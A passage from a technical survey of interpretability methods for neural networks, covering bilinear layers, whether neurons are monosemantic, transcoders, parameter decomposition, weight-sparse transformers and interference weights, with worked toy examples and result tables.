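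Existing models can also be converted to use bilinear layers. Swish belongs to a family of functions, z / (1 + e^(−βz)), with β = 1 in standard SwiGLU. At β = 0 the function is z/2, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on 400 million more tokens, about 0.013% of the three trillion used in its original training. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy given the same extra training with β unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking.

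The converted model may work differently from the original even if its loss is similar. Swish nearly blocks strongly negative gate inputs, while a bilinear layer passes them at full strength. Kong and colleagues found that negative gate inputs matter for grammar in three SwiGLU models, so a model may have to rebuild some mechanisms during conversion. Reading the converted weights would then explain the new model, but not necessarily the original.

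### Following a computation through several layers

The eigendecomposition can in principle continue backwards through a stack of bilinear layers. Each eigenvector of the last layer becomes the output direction u for the layer before it, which gives a new set of eigenvectors. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did this for a two-layer digit classifier. They found that some directions detect sharp strokes specific to a digit, while others detect vague shapes resembling it and count against it. They suggest this helps the model reject lookalikes. But each layer multiplies the number of eigenvectors by the vector's size, so twelve layers with 768 dimensions would give about 4 × 10³⁴ for each output.

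*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by ranking the directions between layers. Its algorithm first rewrites the weights so that each layer's output directions are orthogonal, without changing what the network computes. It then works backwards from the output, measures how much each direction contributes through all later layers, and drops those that contribute least.

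They applied it to a three-layer network that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers. Removing about 70% of the dimensions didn't reduce the network's accuracy, which was about 85%. By one measure of effective size, the connections between layers used only 2 to 13 dimensions, whereas applying the SVD to each layer separately gave 83 to 229. The separate SVDs overstated the layers' complexity because many directions that looked strong had little effect on the final output.

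About 90% of the weight in the first two layers' interactions involved a constant input, which made these layers almost linear and the test easier than the number of layers suggests. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to understand. Their bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses the same algebra to compare whole networks. Its score is the cosine between the complete functions of two networks, and it equals 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. Unlike measures that compare weight matrices entry by entry, this score stays the same when neurons are reordered or weights are rescaled in ways that leave the function unchanged.

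The test used an image classifier trained with a backdoor that made it label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The table shows how clearly each measure separated versions of the model from before and after the backdoor was added.

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Cosine of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| New score, whole model | 0.24 |
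| New score, output "9" only | 0.43 |

The change is clearest in the outputs, but only to someone who already knows about the diamond. The new score needs no images, but it does need an earlier version of the model for comparison. It also treats all input directions as equally likely, which isn't true of real inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied the score to a two-layer language model with bilinear attention, where it showed distinct phases of training that were less clear in other measures. They acknowledge that they have demonstrated how to detect a change more fully than how to find the components responsible for it.

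None of these exact methods works on a standard transformer, whose attention and activation functions aren't polynomials. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies the quadratic form to the activations of language models instead. The learned units can be read from the autoencoder's own weights, but they describe what the model represents, not how its layers compute it. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which writes an entire standard transformer as a single linear operator. That operator differs for every input, so an analyst has to run the model to obtain it, as with Sharkey's m(x).

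## Are there better units than neurons for pairing reading with writing?

Comparing a neuron's reading direction with its writing direction works best if the neuron has one function. If several unrelated things activate it, its two weight vectors mix several functions, and the cosine between them may not describe any of them.

Take a made-up layer with two ReLU neurons and no biases, in a stream whose two coordinates represent two unrelated features. Neuron 1 reads (1, 1) and writes (1, −1). Neuron 2 reads (1, −1) and writes (1, 1). Both cosines are zero, so each neuron seems to write in a direction that it doesn't read. The layer as a whole behaves differently:

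| Features present | Stream vector before | Activations | Layer adds | Stream vector after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Second | (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | (2, −2) | (3, −1) |

When only one feature is present, the layer triples it if it is the first and erases it if it is the second. Two other units would make this visible. One reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 0), with a cosine of 1, and the other reads (0, 1) and writes (1, −1), with a cosine of −0.71. Whether analysts of real models need such substitutes depends on how often neurons combine several functions, and researchers disagree about how often that happens.

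### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

The older view is that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Anthropic (2023) argued this on the grounds that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Superposition seemed to explain such neurons, since a network with more features than neurons would have to share neurons among features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still start from this view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, and add that the features a neuron contributes to depend on the context.

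Early ratings suggested that few neurons in language models were interpretable. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on Anthropic's rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected the older view, which Cammarata had helped establish. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had started the OpenAI project and co-discovered the image-model circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to be stored across a set of unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

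The new estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron's history explains many of the apparent mixtures, whose triggers can seem unrelated in the finished neuron. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

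Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Comparing copies across a 300-fold range of sizes gave a stronger test of superposition. Under superposition, a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron, but the neurons in the smaller copies covered broader concepts instead. For example, a smaller copy has one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger copy has several specific ones.

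The 90% figure is much less certain. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the rater includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The older results came from weaker tools and much smaller models, so both sets of ratings could be accurate for their own models. Oskin's typical neuron, which responded to "power", "York", "who" and "very", was in a model the size of GPT-2 small.

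In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claim by intervening on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLP layers called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons to zero on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later components came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They then grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one group with nearly all the causal importance, although some were polysemantic.

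They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because a vague description would often be enough to rule out random text. In a harder test, the second model predicted the neuron's activation at each token, and they replaced the real values with these predictions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

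If a model needs few neurons on each token, there are fewer units to explain, but inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this advantage shrinks as models grow. The study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Goodfire model, the share rises from 7.8% to about 18% when the count includes the neurons of an always-active shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

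Some of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons may also come from the router, which decides which expert receives a token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. None of this tests whether a neuron has a single function, since a model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if each had a clear role. inneratom-ai has also not yet tested the 90% estimate.

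### One output for several triggers

A neuron can be mixed on the reading side and clear on the writing side. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from the last few layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron is active both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in one about the Gospel writer John. Judged by its triggers, it looks polysemantic, and an automated description of them doesn't mention "John". Judged by its output, it has one job, which is to promote the token "John". (It is a gated neuron whose activation is negative whenever the gate is open, so the direction it adds is the opposite of w_out.)

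Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, looked for neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts at once, and found this in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

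The cosine between the reading and writing directions of a neuron like the one for "John" is hard to interpret, even though the neuron is easy to understand. The neuron has to respond to two contexts, so its reading direction can't point fully along either. If the contexts are two perpendicular directions of equal importance, the reading direction's cosine with each is at most 0.71. Saying that either context leads to the output describes the neuron better than a single pair of directions does.

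Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the learned units of sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that groups of neurons chosen by their triggers and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding these neurons' writing directions to the stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

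The recent results make neurons a reasonable default in large models, particularly for their strong activations and for what they write. But a neuron's weights alone don't fully describe what its layer does. In the made-up layer, each neuron writes in a fixed direction, yet the useful description, "amplify the first feature, erase the second", applies only to the two neurons together.

### Transcoders: a new set of units for the layer

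A transcoder replaces the neurons of an MLP layer with a much larger set of units, few of which are active at once. Unit j has a reading direction e_j and a writing direction d_j, and the transcoder's output is

T(x) = Σ_j ReLU(e_j · x + b_j) d_j + b.

This is the formula of an ordinary MLP layer, so cosines, vocabulary projections and other neuron tools apply without change. The training differs. One runs the original model on text, records the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, and adjusts the transcoder to make ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² small while keeping most units at zero. Some versions penalise activity, and others keep only the largest activations. Because few units can be active at once, each one tends to specialise.

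In 2024, Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda used transcoders to trace circuits through several MLP layers. As with neurons, the virtual weight between an earlier unit j and a later unit i is the dot product e′_i · d_j, where d_j is the earlier unit's writing direction and e′_i is the later unit's reading direction. It can be computed without any input. Multiplying it by the earlier unit's activation gives that unit's contribution to the later one on a particular text. Circuits therefore separate into a fixed part, set by the weights, and a part that depends on the text. However, many of the fixed connections may serve no purpose, because the units' directions overlap in the stream.

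A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea with units that read the stream at one layer and write to several later layers, using a separate writing direction for each. One unit can then represent a feature that neighbouring layers of the original model build up together, but it has no single writing direction to compare with its reading direction.

A transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces. In the made-up layer, a transcoder with the two units suggested above gives the exact output whenever only one feature is present. When both are present, it adds (2, 0) + (1, −1) = (3, −1), while the real layer adds (2, −2). If the two features rarely occur together in the training text, this error hardly affects the transcoder's score, but it could matter on other texts.

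Reconstruction errors can considerably worsen a large model's predictions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cites an experiment in which OpenAI passed the activations at one layer of GPT-4 through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units. The model then predicted text only as well as it had after a tenth of its training. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a vector, but it also loses whatever its active units fail to capture.

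A transcoder with low reconstruction error may still compute its output differently from the layer. Its units are not pieces of the layer's weights, so an analyst who finds a faulty unit doesn't know which of the layer's weights to change.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition keeps the original weights and looks for the parts they consist of. It writes a weight matrix as a sum,

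W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + Δ,

where each part reads one direction v_c and writes one direction u_c, and Δ is whatever the parts leave out. This resembles the SVD, but the directions needn't be at right angles, and there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. That allows for features in superposition.

In the made-up layer, W_in can be split into two such parts. The first reads (1, 0) and sends the pattern (1, 1) to the two neurons, and the second reads (0, 1) and sends (1, −1). Each part corresponds to one feature, although each neuron receives both features. W_in can also be split into its two rows, one per neuron, or in infinitely many other ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing a split. The usual criterion is that, for any given input, removing all but a few of the parts should leave the network's output unchanged.

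In January 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version of this approach, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each part is a complete set of weights for the network. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to an output, keeps the few that contribute most, and trains the parts so that those few reproduce the output. It recovered known mechanisms in toy models but couldn't scale far beyond them, because every part takes as much memory as the whole network.

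Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published in June 2025, reduces the computation needed by giving each part a single matrix and only two directions. It also replaces the gradient estimates with a learned function that assigns each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. A part with g = 1 must stay at full strength, while scaling a part with g = 0 by any factor from 0 to 1 should not affect the output. Training checks this with random factors.

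Random factors can miss harmful combinations. Suppose one part raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 5, so the network uses both, but a method that always removed them together would count both as unimportant because their effects cancel. With thousands of parts, random choices seldom produce the worst combination, because their effects tend to average out. Adversarial parameter decomposition, the 2026 method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore also searches for the factors that damage the output most.

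Its training objective has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in the output when unimportant parts shrink in the most damaging combination found |
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the output when they shrink at random |
| Importance | the number and size of non-zero importance values |
| Frequency | parts that are important on many tokens |
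| Remainder | the squared size of Δ |

The frequency term discourages parts that do several jobs. Even a part with one reading direction and one writing direction can do two jobs. In some runs, parts took on unrelated roles for strongly positive and strongly negative inputs. Cammarata would count a neuron that did this as two clean poles.

### Ten thousand parts of a small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which training left 9,972 in use. An average token needed 205 of them. To see how much of the model these parts capture, they removed Δ and compared the loss with that of the original model at earlier points in its training:

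| Parts in use | Loss | Share of training compute that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows that an increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.84, which is less than 5%, is equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the training compute. The 2.9% increase that Tigges and colleagues accepted may also reflect a considerable loss of ability, although the relation between loss and compute differs from model to model.

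The decomposition also holds up poorly when the search for harmful combinations runs longer. The KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. So some ways of shrinking supposedly unimportant parts ruin the model. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every such attack, but they leave open how much it should withstand.

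When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, the weight parts increased the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active units. But they had trained the weight parts to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer. This advantage disappeared when they matched the training objectives, though the weight parts still held up better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

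Unlike transcoders, the method also applies to attention. The parts of the attention matrices typically span several heads, which makes a single head look like an arbitrary unit for some computations. In layer 1, for example, one part of the query matrix is active on certain forms of "to be" and interacts with a part of the key matrix to detect phrases such as "it is". Bushnaq and colleagues also tested the method by editing weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the effect they expected.

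In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), a co-author of the decomposition, notes that it uses fewer MLP parts than the model has neurons. The four layers have 12,288 neurons, which is more than the MLP and attention parts in use combined. If neurons had to share thousands of extra features, one would expect more parts than neurons. Linsefors believes that features share dimensions in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, because superposition in both places would create too much noise, and the effort of correcting it would probably outweigh the benefit.

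The count alone is weak support, because the training objective rewards using few parts and the parts that matter on each token recover only about 12% of the training compute. Some of the missing performance could come from rare mechanisms that have no part of their own.

### Tying each part to a feature

A decomposition that works in a four-layer model may fail in a larger one. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai attribute this to two causes. The weights alone don't determine which of the many possible decompositions a model uses, and a training signal from the final output has to pass through every later layer before it reaches the matrix being decomposed. Their activation-supported parameter decomposition addresses both problems by learning parts and features together.

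An encoder first turns the stream vector into a list of feature activations and keeps about 32 per token. Feature c then acts as an on/off switch for part c of the matrix, so the reconstructed output is

Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c,

with g_c equal to 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. Training minimises two errors at once. The features must reconstruct the stream vector, and the parts they switch on must reconstruct the matrix's output. The second error arises at the matrix itself, so no signal has to travel back through the network.

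Each unit therefore has one direction that determines whether it is active, one that it reads and one that it writes. This resembles a gated neuron, except that the unit's gate is either on or off. If the gating and reading directions are the same, the unit contributes ReLU(v_c · x) u_c, as a transcoder unit does. Cao and colleagues use this to build a transcoder for a single matrix, which they include in their comparison.

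The tests covered one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. In the first test, a language model was given four text examples that activate one part and one example that activates a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The second test measured the overlap between the sets of tokens that activate two parts. High overlap means the parts are redundant.

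The third test bears directly on pairing. For each part, Cao and colleagues used a separately trained autoencoder to find the output feature that the part affects most, then asked a language model to rate from 1 to 3 how similar the part and the feature are in meaning. The score is relative to random pairs, which score 0. In the fourth test, they removed parts from the weights to change a chosen feature and compared the precision of this edit with that of removing random parts, which scores 1.

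| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out: activation-supported | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Odd one out: transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Odd one out: adversarial | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Token overlap: activation-supported | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Token overlap: transcoder | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Token overlap: adversarial | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Matching meaning: activation-supported | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
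| Matching meaning: transcoder | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Matching meaning: adversarial | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Precision of edits: activation-supported | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Precision of edits: transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Precision of edits: adversarial | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The adversarial method's parts are close to uninterpretable in the two larger models. Adding the local training signal raised the odd-one-out score only a little, to 25% in Gemma and 24% in Qwen. The single-matrix transcoder does about as well as the new method on several tests, which suggests that learning from activations matters more than having a separate gate.

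But the methods are also held to different standards. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the original matrix and that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because these requirements had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. If the parts don't have to add up to the matrix, a part can reproduce what the matrix does on ordinary text without being a piece of it. The editing test is somewhat reassuring, since subtracting the parts from the real weights has the intended kind of effect. But it doesn't show how the model would behave on unusual inputs, where the stricter requirements should help most.

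### From one head to the next

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 parts each, and returned to the recipient task, in which the model has to avoid the repeated name. To find which parts feed which, they took the dot product of one part's writing direction and a later part's reading direction, which is a virtual weight, and multiplied it by the first part's average strength on text where the second is active. Multiplying by this average removes connections between parts that are never active together.

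The strongest connections agree with Merullo and colleagues' SVD finding that duplicate-token head 3.0 passes information to inhibition head 8.6 through head 8.6's values. The new analysis identifies a part of head 3.0's output matrix that is active on repeated names and tokens, and a part of induction head 5.5. Both parts supply the same two value parts of head 8.6, and both respond more strongly to a name's second occurrence than to its first.

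Two interventions support this account. In head 5.5, one query part is active on names, and one key part is active on the tokens after them. Deleting this pair from the weights suppresses the head's induction pattern. Deleting a similar pair from head 8.6 largely suppresses its attention to the repeated name. But the parts are still coarser than the computation. Head 5.5 has to attend to the token after "John" in particular, while the decomposition only has a part for tokens after names in general. Several other parts behave so similarly that their separate roles remain unclear.

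### When input parts and output parts don't match

In an MLP layer, parameter decomposition has the same problem as the SVD, because it splits W_in and W_out separately. To learn how the layer responds to a feature, we have to match input parts with output parts across the activation function, and they may not match one-to-one.

The made-up layer shows the problem. Its output matrix splits into a part that reads the neuron pattern (1, 1) and writes (1, 0), and one that reads (−1, 1) and writes (0, 1). The dot products between the patterns that the input parts send and those that the output parts read are:

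| | Output part for the first feature | Output part for the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Input part for the first feature, sends (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Input part for the second feature, sends (1, −1) | 0 | −2 |

Without an activation function, the parts would match one to one, and the layer would triple the first feature and reverse the second. But ReLU turns the pattern (1, −1) into (1, 0), whose dot products with the two output parts are 1 and −1. The input part for the second feature therefore drives both output parts, so the layer adds (1, −1) in response to that feature.

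One possible remedy is to group parts from different matrices after training. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a clustering method for this but seldom used it, because they found most parts interpretable individually. However, knowing when each part is active doesn't show which input part belongs with which output part. Their finding that most parts of an input matrix interact only weakly at the neurons is a better answer to the problem, because it suggests that mixing like that in the example may often be mild.

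The other remedy is to replace one-to-one matching with a graph of the interactions between input and output parts. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found that input part 2535 reads features for news organisations and is active in text about NBC, ABC and Fox. Of the layer's output parts, it interacts most strongly with number 3885, which is active in news-related text more generally and writes to later features for concepts such as news, papers and tabloids. The layer appears to turn information about particular broadcasters into a general signal for news.

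The two parts differ in meaning, and that difference is what the layer computes. An analyst who paired only parts with identical meanings would miss this step. But the interaction score only ranks likely connections, and its general formula multiplies the two neuron patterns as if no activation function were between them. Removing part 2535 and measuring the response of part 3885 would test the connection directly. A transcoder avoids the matching problem because each of its units crosses the activation function by itself, but it does so by learning new weights.

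### Training a model to have few connections

All these methods look for simple units in a model that nobody designed to have them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead constrained transformers during training to keep most weights at exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

In an ordinary model, a reading direction has hundreds of non-zero entries, and the stream's coordinates have no built-in meaning. In a sparse model, most of these entries are zero. Rotating the stream would destroy the zeros, so the coordinates can acquire meanings of their own, and one can read a neuron's input and output weights as short lists.

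One of the circuits closes quotation marks in Python code, where a string that opens with a single or double mark must end with the same kind. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes the two kinds. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output in its keys, to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's output in its values, to copy the kind of mark to the end of the string. At each step, one component directly reads what another writes.

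The constraint makes models less capable for their size. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They report preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones. Apart from that work, the approach explains only models trained this way. The circuits also come from simple tasks that the researchers wrote by hand.

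## How many large weight connections does the network use?

Virtual weights are almost never exactly zero, so they connect nearly every pair of units. Some of these connections carry out the network's computation. Others are interference weights, which arise only because directions in the stream overlap. Turner and colleagues define them as irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. An analyst who reads a circuit from the largest virtual weights needs to know whether interference weights can also be large.

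### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to pass three unrelated features through a two-dimensional stream and recover each one at the other end. It gives them directions 120 degrees apart and reads them with the same three directions. The virtual weights are then:

| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of the first | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reader of the second | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
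| Reader of the third | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The task needs only the three entries of 1. The other six connect unrelated features. As with the pentagon of five features, a ReLU after the readers removes the false signals these six produce, as long as only one feature is present. Here the ReLU needs no bias because the false signals are negative. If two features are present, each of their readers receives 0.5, half of what it should. If all three are present equally, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, their directions cancel, and the stream vector is the same as when none is present.

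No choice of reading directions can remove all six unwanted entries and keep the other three. The table is the product of a matrix with two columns and a matrix with two rows, so its rank is at most two, while a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank three. Also, among d directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) or more. For three directions in a plane, this minimum is 0.5, so the arrangement above is the best possible.

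An interference weight can be as large as the weights a network needs. If two features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1, the virtual weight between them is −1. Sharing can still reduce error when features are rare. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, with strength 1 and independently of the other, leaving one out gives an average squared error of 0.01, while sharing the dimension gives 0.0002.

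Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) points out that when features overlap in both the input and output layers of a weight matrix, the overlaps multiply. Suppose each layer has three features at 120 degrees to one another, and the network needs only one connection, of strength 1, between the first feature of each layer. Storing it creates eight other virtual weights, each equal to the overlap between the input features times the overlap between the output features. Four of them are −0.5 and four are 0.25. In a real network, such by-products of many connections add up, and occasionally they help.

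### A toy model with known answers

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small networks whose correct connections they knew. The simplest one compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then has to recover each feature at its own output. Ideally, each feature would have a virtual weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to all others.

They considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. The two can give different results. A weight of 0.7 whose ideal value is 1 contains interference of −0.3 by the first definition but is a useful weight by the second, which Turner and colleagues later adopted.

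When Olah and colleagues trained a copy of the network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing two copies could therefore identify interference without running either network on data, but it requires a second trained network and a way to match features between the two.

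In this simple network, useful weights are easy to recognise by their size. Anthropic's earlier work on a language model had suggested that real cases are harder, so Olah and colleagues built a network that has to compute a random set of connections among 128 features in 16 dimensions. In that network, useful weights and interference weights overlap strongly in size. They had to search for settings that produced this overlap, and they describe the work as very preliminary, so it shows that the overlap is possible but not how common it is. In some of the settings they rejected, separately trained copies ended up with the same arrangement of features. The interference would then match too, so comparing copies would not reveal it.

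### Connections that Claude 3.5 Haiku never used

Anthropic studied a large model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by replacing its MLP layers with a transcoder. According to Turner and colleagues, many of the virtual weights between the transcoder's units went unused over millions of tokens because the two units each weight connected were never active together. Anthropic suggested that these were interference weights but had no further evidence.

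Two units that are never active together in a sample of text may be active together in rarer text. A strong negative weight between two units can also keep them from being active together. Suppose a unit becomes active when its total input exceeds 1. If one negative connection subtracts 1 and the other connections add 1.5, the total is 0.5 and the unit stays off. A filter that counts only joint activity would discard the negative connection as unused, although removing it would switch the unit on.

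### A one-layer transformer written out in full

Turner and colleagues then looked for interference weights in a trained language model small enough that they could measure the effect of these weights on the loss. It has one layer, a 256-dimensional stream, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. The model has no normalisation and no biases, so each path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

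A transcoder of 4,096 units replaces the neurons, and adding its error back as a separate correction keeps the model's output exact. Everything else is a virtual weight between the inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), the transcoder units and the output logits.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21.0 million |
| Input to transcoder unit | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder unit to logit | 16.8 million |
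| Input to logit, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to transcoder unit, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Attention score between two inputs, in one of four heads | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million weights, more than a hundred times the model's 2.9 million parameters. Training can't adjust these weights individually, because changing any parameter changes many of them.

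### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A virtual weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output. Let a be the list of amounts that the weight adds to each token's logit at some position in a text, and p the list of probabilities that the model predicts there. Then

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)],

where Var_p is the variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability, and E is the average over all positions. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight.

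For a weight w that leads to a single logit j, the formula simplifies to

½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)],

where s is the strength of the source. A large weight has little effect if its source is rarely active or if its target is never a plausible next token. Take a source that is always active with strength 1. A weight of 0.5 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.026. A weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0002, less than a hundredth as much.

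A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss from removing it. Unlike effectiveness, helpfulness shows whether the weight improves the predictions, and it is negative for a harmful weight. In the example, removing the weight of 0.5 lowers its target's probability from 0.30 to 0.21. This raises the loss by 0.37 nats where the target is the correct next token and lowers it by 0.13 nats where it isn't. The weight is therefore helpful if its target is correct more than about 25% of the time.

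Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to determine whether a weight helps or hurts on average. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights but helpfulness only for samples and selected examples.

### The largest weight from "IN"

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". The largest weight leading directly from "IN" to a logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Nothing in the text would make the weight large if training could set it separately, so Turner and colleagues attribute its size to overlapping directions.

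The weight does little damage because other paths keep the probability of "utions" close to zero. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, the top of the list contained only plausible upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

Even a whole path can give its highest score to a token the network doesn't predict. For this prediction, the highest-scoring token is " Mrs" for the direct path from the input, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP layer. The network predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score. As in Oskin's measurements of larger models, the prediction comes only from the sum of many contributions.

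### When the largest weights are the useful ones

One transcoder unit responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". The large weights are also helpful, and ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list, so an analyst who looked only at the raw weights would have understood this unit correctly.

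A unit for word endings in French and other European languages is a more typical example of the difficulty. Its largest weights point to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Ranking weights by effectiveness moves these down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones, because a weight can have a considerable effect and still make predictions worse on average.

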